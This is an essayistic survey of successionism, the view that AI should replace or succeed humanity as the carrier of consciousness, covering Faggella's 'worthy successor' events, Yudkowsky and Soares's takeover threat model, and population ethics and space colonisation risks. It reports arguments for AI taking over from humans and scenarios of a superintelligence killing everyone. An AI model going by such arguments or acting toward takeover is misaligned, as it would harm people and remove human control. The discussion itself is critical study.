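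## Faggella's worthy successor: AI preferred to humanity as the carrier of consciousness

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcast host, would like AI to take over even if humanity could survive, whereas Lavazza and Vilaça wanted artificial successors only if humanity was doomed. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor", meaning one so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. This definition appears at the start of WIRED magazine's report on an event he held in 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society republished an extract of the report.

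### From mind children to successionism

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would displace humanity, and he thought people should regard the machines as their offspring. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in a 1994 essay whether robots would inherit the Earth, and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." He said people owe their minds to all the creatures that struggled through evolution, and should make sure that effort is not wasted. Both men also expected people to move their own minds into machines, so some of the successors would be former humans.

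Later advocates rely less on uploading. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the succession from humans to AI inevitable and said people should prepare for it without fear. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded a movement called effective accelerationism in 2022. He wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even if that harms humanity, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The AI researcher Andrew Critch named these views successionism.

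Successionists may mean that AI should be in charge, or that AI should replace people as the beings that have experiences. Either claim can be true without the other, since an unconscious AI might govern contented humans, and conscious AIs might live beside humans under human laws. Faggella's successor would both control the future and carry consciousness into it.

### What would make a successor worthy

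At a symposium in New York in September 2025, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. The flame stood for the capacity for experience and moral value, which may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could spread consciousness much further than humans can and enjoy kinds of bliss and value that no human can imagine.

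Faggella sees no reason to tie every moral hope to human chromosomes forever, and he has dismissed permanent human rule as an "eternal hominid kingdom". In *Joscha Bach*, a podcast episode named after its guest, he says his series explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". A machine would not qualify merely by defeating humanity.

WIRED reported that Faggella said at the San Francisco event that the successor must be conscious and capable of "autopoiesis". Biologists use this word for the way a living thing keeps producing itself, but Faggella extends it to evolving and generating new kinds of experience. He wants to see growth in "potentia", the philosopher Spinoza's term for the power to persist and act.

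A successor could outlast the stars and still fail either requirement.

| What takes over | Conscious? | Keeps developing? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying factories that feel nothing | No | Yes | Nothing of value in itself, if value lies in experience |
| Countless tiny minds repeating one pleasure | Yes | No | Pleasure, but no knowledge, variety or friendship |
| Inventive minds that are miserable | Yes | Yes | Consciousness, but perhaps in a universe worse than an empty one |
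| Varied minds that enjoy life and care about each other | Yes | Yes | Much of what people value, though not the people |

The miserable minds meet both requirements, and only the word "gladly" in Faggella's definition rules them out. Anyone planning a handover would therefore also have to check that the successor's life was good, but there is no reliable test even for whether a machine is conscious.

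The definition also makes human preference the standard, and a superintelligence might be able to change what people prefer. An addict may want a drug more than anything else even if it isn't good for them. Likewise, people who spent years with a very persuasive AI might come to prefer its rule whether or not it was worthy. To avoid this, they would have to judge the AI before it could influence them, when they would know least about it.

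Faggella does not want to hand over power soon. He warned his San Francisco audience that the race to build AGI was reckless, and told WIRED that he was arguing for slower progress, if anything, not for the destruction of humanity. He has also called for international coordination to restrain the race.

### The symposia in San Francisco and New York

About 100 AI researchers, philosophers and technologists attended the San Francisco event. In his invitation to WIRED's reporter, Faggella wrote that it would focus on "posthuman transition" rather than on AGI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". One speaker, the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson, warned that building AI without understanding consciousness could lead people to enslave something that can suffer or trust something that can't.

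The New York symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who covered it for Vox, could name only the keynote speakers. She met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

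Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. He accepted that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. By that standard, a library that survived humanity would also keep the human spirit alive. The flame in Faggella's comparison stands for experience, and a machine does not acquire experience simply by learning from people who had it.

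Samuel calls successionism highly influential. Her evidence includes the guests' employers and prominent investors' support for effective accelerationism. Marc Andreessen, for example, listed some of its thinkers among his "patron saints". Her evidence shows that the view has reached people with power over AI, but not how many of them hold it. Carson attended but disagreed, and some of the others Samuel met hoped to keep a version of humanity going.

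Faggella's podcast guests differ too. The *Martin Rees* episode presents the astronomer's belief that humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, but according to the episode's title, we should step aside only if the new beings are conscious. The *Joe Carlsmith* episode presents the philosopher's alternative, in which the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI. Such a civilisation could still include humans.

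### Loeb and Musk on carrying consciousness to the stars

The astrophysicist Avi Loeb, who suggested moving civilisation to a cluster of galaxies, has also predicted that AI will supersede natural intelligence. In *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, he writes that AI systems could cross interstellar space and "last longer than stars". He calls them the ultimate winners of Darwin's survival of the fittest. He says that humanity might destroy itself within centuries, and that the rest of the universe will remember us only if we launch something durable first.

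No machine has come close to lasting that long. NASA's two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, still work, but their nuclear power supplies are running down. A line of machines that repaired and copied themselves might outlast even the smallest stars, but over so many generations, the machines best at copying themselves would tend to become the most common. If machines without consciousness took fewer resources to copy, they could crowd out the conscious ones.

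Survival is also a poor guide to value. Loeb himself says that microbes, or crocodiles in the swamps of other planets, might outlast intelligent species. Few people would conclude that microbes should replace us. He adds that the "flame of consciousness" in our bodies could pass to AI avatars, which would promote our goals as if they were our children. If that were possible, the avatars would preserve something of value rather than merely last, but he doesn't explain how the transfer would work.

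Elon Musk has used similar language for years, often saying that humanity must settle other planets to preserve "the light of consciousness". In that context he means keeping people alive in case a catastrophe destroys civilisation on Earth. He also sided with humanity in his best-known argument about succession. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused him of "speciesism" for disagreeing that people should let digital minds take over.

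Musk has more recently given AI a larger role. SpaceX acquired xAI, his AI company, in February 2026. In the announcement, he talked about building "a sentient sun" to understand the universe and extend the light of consciousness to the stars, but did not say whether the consciousness would be human. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he was very pro-human and wanted people to come along. But he expected human minds to become a tiny share of all intelligence, and doubted that humans could then stay in charge.

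In his statements, Musk therefore favours preserving humans, but not necessarily keeping them in control. He and Faggella both want consciousness to spread and expect most future minds to be artificial, but they disagree on whether it would matter if humans disappeared.

### Whether the flame would survive the handover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Losing the Future*, part of the book's online supplement, describes what might follow. Ten thousand years from now, the AI might have enclosed every star within 10,000 light-years to harvest its energy, with "nobody and nothing" happy about it.

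Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A particular feature of minds will exist in the far future mainly if something powerful wants it to.
2. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its performance. No known law makes this produce a system that wants happy conscious beings to exist.
3. Consciousness is probably unnecessary for efficient thought. The chess computer Deep Blue played well by estimating its chances of winning, and pleasure and pain would not have improved its play.
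4. An AI that began without consciousness would therefore have little reason to acquire it. One that began with it might remove it, unless it served the AI's goals or the AI valued it for its own sake.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer step 3 as a guess and support it with an example from history. Some enthusiasts used to insist that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron, and engineers then found other ways. Intelligence therefore doesn't require a copy of the brain, but AI built in other ways may still have experiences. If functionalists are right, a flexible enough intelligence might be conscious whether or not anyone wanted it to be.

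*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows that the most efficient form of very deep reflection may naturally be conscious. Even then, an AI whose goal was to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible would not need deep reflection for most of its work, so consciousness would be rare. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. They give these estimates only "if forced", and say they would not be shocked to be wrong.

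Even an AI that cared about happiness might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each at maximum pleasure forever. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a tragedy compared with a future of varied lives and people who care about one another. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would disagree, but Faggella's demand for new kinds of experience would also rule out this future.

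Faggella can accept nearly all of this, because it concerns the AI that current methods would probably produce, and he already calls the race to build it reckless. It is much harder for Verdon to answer, because the more someone cares about how far consciousness spreads, the less sense it makes to hurry. On Toby Ord's figures for the shrinking reachable universe, raising the chance of a future full of good conscious lives by one percentage point would justify a delay of at least 50 million years.

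### Who decides what is more valuable

Samuel mainly objects that successionists rank humans and machines on a scale that does not exist. In her words, "Value isn't dispensed from some cosmic vantage point". Things are valuable to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves and each other. An AI that could do everything better would not make a person's life worth less to that person or their family.

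The objection works well against anyone who measures value by intelligence, energy use or complexity. For example, one standard definition of complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce a pattern. Random noise is the most complex pattern by this definition, because no short program can produce it, yet nobody thinks a universe of noise would be ideal. "Potentia" has no agreed formula, so it avoids such a clear counterexample, but this also makes it hard to tell whether a successor has more of it than we do.

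Samuel's argument works less well against a successor with experiences of its own. Things would matter to a conscious machine, so its life could have value in exactly her sense. She could still say that nobody has a neutral way to weigh its life against ours. But people already compare the interests of humans and animals without a perfect measure, and most would not give up all such comparisons.

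Samuel does not want to preserve humanity exactly as it is. Farming changed the human jaw, and brain chips or genetic tools could change people much more. She thinks the usual defence of humanism, such as Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human", is insufficient because "human" has never been a fixed category. She wants a humanism with criteria for which changes to accept. Her position allows for descendants very unlike us, but she thinks the choice should not fall to a small group of technologists who want to escape democratic control.

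According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that humans built civilisation and should therefore continue to run it. He said AI systems might join the conversation, but it would remain a human one, and he called this attitude "human chauvinism". The article objects that he never explained what makes human life good, so his defence had little positive content. Having built civilisation may also give humans a stronger claim to govern the Earth than to govern galaxies they have never visited.

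*Mind Children* presented the machines as humanity's descendants, and a LessWrong post, *Why I am not a successionist*, disputes that comparison. It contrasts two ways chimpanzees might have given way to something better. In one, they gradually evolve into humans. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Both results might be equally good, but the llamas would have displaced the chimpanzees instead of descending from them. The post favours a future of human descendants even if they spread more slowly and have less total well-being.

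How much this matters depends on why someone cares about descendants. People who value the continuation of their family or species will see a large difference between human and AI descendants. Others feel no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to conscious AIs, since either might have values quite unlike their own. But the post makes an exception if extinction is nearly inevitable, in which case it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. This is close to Lavazza and Vilaça's position.

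### Defending humanity without proving it is best

Some critics reject the demand that humanity justify its existence. They argue that people have a right to protect themselves and pursue their own goals, even if someone has shown that another arrangement would be better. A family, for example, can refuse to leave its home without showing that it would enjoy the house more than anyone else. On this view, even if Faggella proved that machines would live better lives, people would still be entitled to keep existing.

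One reply is that the other side could claim the same right. AI developers could say they don't have to justify their goal of building a successor, and a superintelligence could say the same about taking over the galaxy. If nobody has to give reasons, the strongest party wins, and humans may not be the strongest for long.

This reply confuses defending oneself with taking from others. A right to pursue one's goals does not include a right to risk everyone else's lives, just as a right to stay in one's home does not include a right to seize the neighbours' houses. So people may resist being replaced, but an AI developer may not impose replacement on them. If conscious AIs already existed, the same limit would forbid people from destroying or enslaving them just out of preference for a human future.

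The harder case involves no theft or violence. People might gradually hand over their work and decisions to machines because the machines did better, until humans had no influence left. A right of self-defence offers little guidance on how to prevent that, so people who want to keep control would need laws or institutions as well as a right to object.

### Replacement without consent

Nobody has asked the people a successor would replace. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel says the average person would care about making sure humanity remains human, a goal that many people who plan for the long-term future ignore. Samuel likewise thinks most people would find the views she heard in New York repugnant. Neither cites a survey, but both are probably right about replacement that involves killing people.

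A successionist might answer that each generation already replaces the one before without its consent. Parents die whether they like it or not, and they don't choose their children's values. But children don't normally cause their parents' deaths, and parents usually choose to have children. A superintelligence that took over this century would cut short the lives of people who had never agreed to create it.

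Replacement could in principle be voluntary. People who came to know and admire a particular AI might regard it as their heir and decide not to have children. If every couple had one child, the population would halve each generation, and eight billion people would fall to about one in 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. On Ord's figures, cosmic expansion would put about one part in five million of the reachable universe beyond the successor's reach in that time. Anyone who favours succession for the sake of the distant future would therefore lose little by waiting for consent.

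A plan that required humans to disappear would have to override those who would never agree, but spreading consciousness does not require this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that nothing launched from Earth could affect more than a few billion galaxies. A worthy successor could leave the whole Milky Way to humans and their descendants and still have more than 99.9999999 per cent of those galaxies.

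Faggella could object that humans left in control might prevent the successor from leaving Earth. That would be a reason to let it leave, or to agree in advance on how to share the universe, but not a reason for humanity to end. A successor wise enough to deserve the other galaxies could presumably be trusted to leave one galaxy to humans.

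## Is it better that consciousness lasts longer?

Dyson's sleepers would make conscious life last as long as physics allows, and Faggella's successor would carry it further than humans can. Both plans assume that it is better for conscious life to last, which is premise 2 of the lifeboat argument. People who accept that premise may have any of three claims in mind:

- Beings who already exist should not die.
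- New beings should come into existence.
- Consciousness as such should never cease.

Suppose everyone now alive became immortal and stopped having children. Consciousness would never cease, but no one new would ever live. If people instead went on having children forever, there would be endless new lives, but each person would still die at 80.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that prioritizes preventing suffering, imagines a world where everyone strongly prefers not to have children and is no worse off for it. Their species would end without violence or disappointment. Someone who doesn't find that ending regrettable probably objects to death rather than to the absence of new people.

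It is harder to say why consciousness should never cease. If everyone in Dyson's society hibernated at once, there would be long periods with no experience anywhere, yet the sleepers would seem to lose nothing if they all woke up as planned. A better reason to want continuity is that humanity is worth keeping. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses a version of this idea from the philosopher Johann Frick, who thinks that humanity is valuable for its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that the right response to a valuable thing is to want it to go on existing. This would explain why many people want humanity to continue without wanting to make its population as large as possible.

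Mogensen doubts that humanity qualifies, because it is also capable of great evil and is wiping out many other species, which deserve to continue too. Even if humanity does qualify, the idea supports saving people and their culture more than it supports Faggella's plan, since someone who wants to keep a valuable thing won't gladly exchange it for a better one.

### What a million more years would add

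Suppose a lifeboat gives conscious life another million years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a century. That makes 10¹⁴ extra lives. If all are good, how much value they add depends on the theory of population ethics.

| View | What 10¹⁴ extra good lives add |
|---|---|
| Total view | Their combined well-being, however many people have lived before |
| Critical-level view | Only well-being above a set level, so good lives below it make the world worse |
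| Average view | Something only if these lives are better than the average of all other lives |
| Variable-value view | Less and less as the number of lives grows |
| Person-affecting view | Nothing, except to people alive today who will see those years or care about them |
| Procreation asymmetry | Nothing, although miserable lives would make the world worse |

The total view gives lifeboat proposals the most support, but it has a consequence that Parfit called repugnant. For any population of superb lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. He pictured these lives as free of suffering but containing only muzak and potatoes. Applied to time, the view implies that a civilisation could make its future ten times as valuable by lasting 10,000 times as long at a thousandth of the quality.

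A critical level avoids this. If the level is 10 and each extra life is worth 8, each one lowers the total by 2. Mogensen applies this to a future described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which copies of human minds that run for a few minutes or hours do most of the work. Such lives would probably fall below the level, so a lifeboat full of them would be a catastrophe even if every copy enjoyed its existence.

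The average view implies that a world with one person who is slightly happier than our average is better than our world of eight billion people. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook, observes that almost everyone prefers our world. The average view also implies that adding people who suffer makes the world better, as long as everyone else suffers more.

On the variable-value view, the value of a population is its average well-being multiplied by a function of its size that rises steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose the average stays the same and each million years adds half of the value that remains to be gained. The first million years would then add 50 per cent of all possible value, the tenth about 0.1 per cent and the twentieth less than a millionth. If all the animals that have ever lived count as part of the population, the function may already have levelled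 off, and another million years would add very little value unless they raised the average.

Mogensen uses a numerical example to show that the procreation asymmetry doesn't imply that an early end is better. It seems to imply this because some future lives will be miserable and, on this view, the happy ones can't make up for them.

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
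| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B only adds a life worth living to A, so under the asymmetry it is no worse. C is better than B because total well-being is higher and the two people share it equally. C therefore can't be worse than A, even though the first person is worse off and the only other change is a new life that supposedly counts for nothing. Adding good lives can apparently cancel out a loss, so it might also cancel out the badness of some miserable lives.

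It can also cancel out gains. Suppose the first person rises from 5 to 6 while the second gets a life worth 1. This outcome is worse than both having 5, which under the asymmetry is no better than A, so it is not better than A either, despite the first person's gain. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore can't easily defend survival by pointing to other benefits, such as the preservation of human culture.

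### What has to last

In an interview recorded in December 2025 and published by Qureshi and Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group, Mogensen argued that consciousness may be neither sufficient nor necessary for a being to have moral standing, that is, to matter for its own sake.

He imagines a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. It has no thoughts, desires, pleasure or pain. He doubts that it has a stronger moral claim on us than an identical creature that experiences nothing. If he is right, consciousness could last forever in one such creature without preserving anything important.

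A being may matter morally even if it feels no pleasure or pain. Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have intellectual and moral goals but never feel any emotion. Mogensen agrees with him that it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat.

The case that a being could matter for its own sake without consciousness is more tentative. A being with real desires is arguably better off when it gets what it wants and worse off when it doesn't. Desires may depend on emotions, but Mogensen sees some reason to think that emotions could exist without consciousness. Another possible basis for mattering is autonomy, the capacity to reflect on one's desires and direct one's own life. A dieter who wants cake but wishes not to want it is reflecting in this way. Mogensen suspects that autonomy does require consciousness, because experience may be what justifies a rational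 being's beliefs. But if either desire or autonomy can exist without consciousness and is enough for a being to matter, Lavazza and Vilaça's unconscious robots could matter for their own sake, and a future without experience would not be a total failure.

There may also be no fact about whether a machine is conscious. Mogensen describes someone in a cabin who sees a distant shape each morning and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shape has always been a deer, but one day it is a robot deer. Whether the robot is "one of those" may have no answer, because the observer never decided whether the phrase meant living deer or anything that looked like one from the cabin. There may likewise be no answer to whether "that horrible feeling" applies to a machine that performs the same computations as a brain in pain but has no neurons. If so, no test could show whether a silicon lifeboat had saved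 consciousness, and its builders would have to decide which features of a mind they cared about.

### If it all ends anyway

Some people want consciousness to last because they think an eventual end makes everything pointless now. The philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected this in his 1971 essay *The Absurd*. He argued that if our actions now won't matter in a million years, then nothing about the world in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will have stopped mattering.

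A longtermist would reject Nagel's claim that the distant future doesn't matter now, since we have reason to prevent suffering whenever it occurs. But Nagel also argued that many reasons for acting don't depend on anything beyond a person's life. Someone with a headache has a good reason to take an aspirin, whatever happens to the galaxy. He added that if a life of 70 years is absurd, an eternal one would be absurd forever. He thought the sense of absurdity comes from our ability to step back and doubt the things we take seriously, which an immortal could do too.

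Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argued that we depend heavily on other people living after us. He asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. In another scenario, the human race becomes infertile and slowly disappears, although nobody dies early. He expected many people to lose interest in long-term projects such as cancer research, and perhaps also in scholarship and art. He concluded that the survival of people not yet born matters more to us, in some ways, than our own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that music, friendship and relief from pain would keep their value.

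Scheffler's argument gives even people who hold a person-affecting view some reason to care about future generations, because people now alive may lead better lives if they expect successors. But it doesn't show that they need successors forever. Scheffler discussed a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh at the boy, though an asteroid due next month would horrify them.

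The value of our lives can't depend entirely on people living after us, either. If the last generation's lives were pointless because nobody came after them, the generation before would be followed only by pointless lives, so their own would be pointless too. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation, including ours. Scheffler's view therefore supports protecting humanity over the coming centuries much more than escaping heat death.

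### Boredom

An endless life might not be worth having. In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a woman in a Karel Čapek play who has stayed 42 for 300 years by taking a drug. She has become cold and indifferent, and refuses another dose. Williams thought some desires, such as the wish to finish a book, give people a reason to go on living. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually exhaust those desires. If it changes so much that she keeps acquiring new ones, she might not care about the future of the person she becomes.

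The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures, such as good food, music and love, stay rewarding if people space them out. Elina might also have been less bored if her friends had lived as long as she did. Even if Williams is right, his argument is a reason only for individuals to die eventually, not for consciousness to end, because each new generation finds the world fresh.

A whole civilisation could face something like boredom. Mogensen discusses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's idea that the first ascent of a mountain or proof of a theorem is worth the most, and that repetitions are worth less and less. A civilisation that lasted long enough might run out of important firsts. If the value of its achievements depends on their average quality, a long decline could make its history worse. Some artists would likewise have had better careers if they had retired early. This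 doesn't affect the value of happiness, which can be just as good the thousandth time. A mind with finite memory could also escape boredom by forgetting, but it would then repeat itself without knowing.

### More time for suffering

If the extra million years contain more misery than happiness, making them last longer makes things worse. Torres, who accused successor enthusiasts of "digital eugenics", argued in 2018 that spreading through space would increase the danger of war and even annihilation. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) contains Torres's own summary of the argument:

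1. People on different worlds would grow apart through natural selection, changes to their bodies and brains, and separate cultures, until they became different species.
2. These species would struggle to understand one another, and might doubt that the others were conscious. Each would arm itself out of mistrust and so alarm its neighbours.
3. No government could keep the peace over such distances. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to get back.
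4. Threats of retaliation would not work either, because with so many possible attackers, a victim might not know whom to strike.

Torres concluded that humanity should put off colonising space, and that "the longer the delay, the better", according to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that these problems depend on distance. Messages take minutes or hours within the Solar System but years or decades between nearby stars, a delay he compares to those in ancient empires. He also thinks defenders would have a huge advantage, and that anyone who wanted resources could take one of billions of undefended stars. On weapons that could destroy a galaxy, he calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if converted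 entirely into energy.

Ćirković is less convincing about motives. He says that aggression comes from natural selection and that minds free of biology would leave it behind. But he also argues that an AI devoted to making spaceships would outcompete one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its descendants. That competition is also natural selection, and it could favour aggression wherever it helped an AI spread. He has a stronger point about diversity. It is likely to increase on Earth as well, so if it justified a ban on settling space, it could also justify suppressing freedom at home. And if aliens exist, some may colonise the galaxy whatever humans decide.

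A peaceful galaxy could still contain enormous suffering. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) agrees with Ćirković that settled star systems may be easy to defend. But the same defences would stop outsiders from rescuing the inhabitants if their own regime tortured them.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2015), Brian Tomasik expects space colonisation to increase total suffering, for instance by spreading wild animals to other planets. Whether that makes colonisation bad overall depends on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. Suppose 99 out of every 100 future lives are worth +10 each and the other is worth −100. Their total value is +890. If each unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, the total is −10, and every further century of lives in this mix makes the universe worse.

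The risk is greater if there is a limit to how good the world can be but no limit to how bad. Forethought points out that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system comes close to the best possible world, while suffering adds up across stars, the worst future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that future would then give human survival a negative expected value. Forethought treats this as a problem for the idea of an upper limit, but someone who finds both assumptions plausible has a reason to hope that consciousness does not spread.

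Few people who prioritise reducing suffering want to bring about extinction. Simon Knutsson, who has written in favour of an empty world, defends trying to persuade people to stop having children but rejects violence. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on The Weight of Suffering* notes that someone can believe no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering and still oppose extinction because of other values. Tomasik advises against opposing other people's plans for space and would rather help make a future in space go well if it happens.

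In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt proposes that nobody should start any effectively irreversible colonisation until someone has demonstrated reliable limits on the suffering it could cause. His examples include self-copying probes and microbes sent to seed life around distant stars. Kaku's seed would fail this test because its makers could never check what it had produced.

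### Could extinction be good?

Most philosophers who doubt that human extinction would be bad are thinking of animals. People farm billions of them in poor conditions and destroy the habitats of many more. Mogensen shows that here too the answer depends on the theory. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, on the total view enough of them could be worth more than a flourishing human civilisation. If their lives are mostly bad, a civilisation that reduces their numbers unintentionally does some good.

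The same uncertainty affects one of the most appealing arguments for a lifeboat. When the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, only humans or their successors could save the other animals. If those animals have good lives, that is a reason to want humanity to survive. On a critical-level view, it may be a reason against humanity's survival, because even mildly pleasant lives could fall below the critical level.

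Mogensen told Qureshi and Wiblin that he still thinks extinction would be very bad, though these arguments should make people less certain. Cruelty to animals might end, as the general acceptance of slavery did. An asteroid or a hostile AI that killed all humans would probably also be terrible for wild animals, so concern for them is a poor reason to welcome most of the likely disasters.

### Survival or quality

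A civilisation could survive and avoid widespread misery, yet achieve only a small part of what was possible. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that this is likely, because a single serious moral mistake could lose most of the value of an otherwise wonderful future. For example, if the value of a future were the product of ten factors, a civilisation that scored 80 per cent on each would achieve only about 11 per cent of the best possible result.

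Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that a future in which it survives would be worth 10 per cent of the best possible one.

| Change | Chance of survival | Quality if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Make survival certain | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Triple the quality | 80% | 30% | 0.24 |

Making survival certain adds 0.02, while tripling the quality adds 0.16, eight times as much. This is because survival was already likely, while quality was far below its maximum.

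The example doesn't show which change is easier to make. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth as much as raising quality from 10 to 10.125 per cent, so someone who knows how to improve survival but not quality should work on survival. The result also depends on quality being low. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might improve over time until it came close to the best possible. Forethought answers that a dictator with lasting power could understand what was good and not care, or avoid finding out.

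Efforts to make survival more likely can make the future worse. In one of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian control would make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. If surviving without that government is worth 1, creating it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. An AI ordered to put the survival of consciousness above everything else would still create the government.

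How long a civilisation lasts is different from its chance of survival, which can't rise above 100 per cent. On the total view, a civilisation that lasts ten times as long at the same quality is worth ten times as much, so ending early is one way a future can fall short of the best. But if the future is bad overall, lasting longer makes it proportionally worse.

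## Can anything done now last that long?

People can make the future longer or better only if something they do now keeps having an effect. A lifeboat plan adopted this century would have to stay in force for about a billion years before the Sun made it necessary, and no human institution has lasted a ten-thousandth of that time.

### When the risks add up to a finite sum

Let rₙ be the risk that a civilisation dies out in its nth century, given that it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving N centuries is

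(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_N).

For small risks, this is close to e raised to the power −(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N). So, as long as no single risk is 100 per cent, the civilisation has some chance of lasting forever if and only if the sum of its future risks is finite.

| Risk in each century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | A billion years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero | Zero |
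| 10% divided by the number of the century | 74% | 59% | 19% | Zero |
| 10%, then half as much each century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the bottom row, the risks are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, which add up to 20 per cent. In the middle row, the risk also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit.

Physics may rule out surviving forever, but the same arithmetic applies to long finite periods. A 50% chance of lasting a billion years requires an average risk of no more than about 7 in 100 million per century.

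Spare copies are one way to reduce the risks. *Survival Strategies* (2008) distinguishes two ways to last a long time, "being many or being smart". Natural selection relies on numbers, while a single civilisation has to rely on intelligence. But a civilisation can also become many by copying itself, as in the slowly growing set of backups mentioned earlier, from Sandberg and Armstrong's *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012).

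Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed each century, independently of the others, and the survivors replace any that are lost. The chance of losing all n copies in the same century is then 1 in 10ⁿ. If the civilisation adds two copies each time its age grows tenfold, the risk in century t is about 1/t², and these risks add up to a finite sum. It would need only 24 copies in the trillionth century.

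The hard part is keeping the copies independent. If an event that destroys every copy happens on average once every million centuries, the civilisation will last an average of at most a million centuries, however many copies it has.

### Tarsney's model of fading effects

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how quickly later events erase the effects of what people do now. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to reduce existential risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and he counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

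He deliberately assumes a very small increase in the chance of survival. If everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, he assumes, the chance would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Two kinds of event can later cancel the benefit. A catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money had helped to save. Alternatively, a new intelligent species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, so that there would have been a civilisation even if humanity had died out. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit is then

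p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and V(t) is the value of civilisation per year at time t.

In one version of the model, humanity stays on Earth, V never changes, and everything ends after 500 million years. In the other, people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. The number of settled stars grows as the cube of time, so over much of the range, dividing r by ten multiplies the benefit by about 10,000. The table gives the benefit as a multiple of what the health programmes achieve.

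| Average time between cancelling events | Benefit if humanity stays on Earth | Benefit if it settles the stars | Time by which 99% of the benefit has arrived, with settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 | 10,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
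| 1 billion years | 4.7 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 10 billion years |

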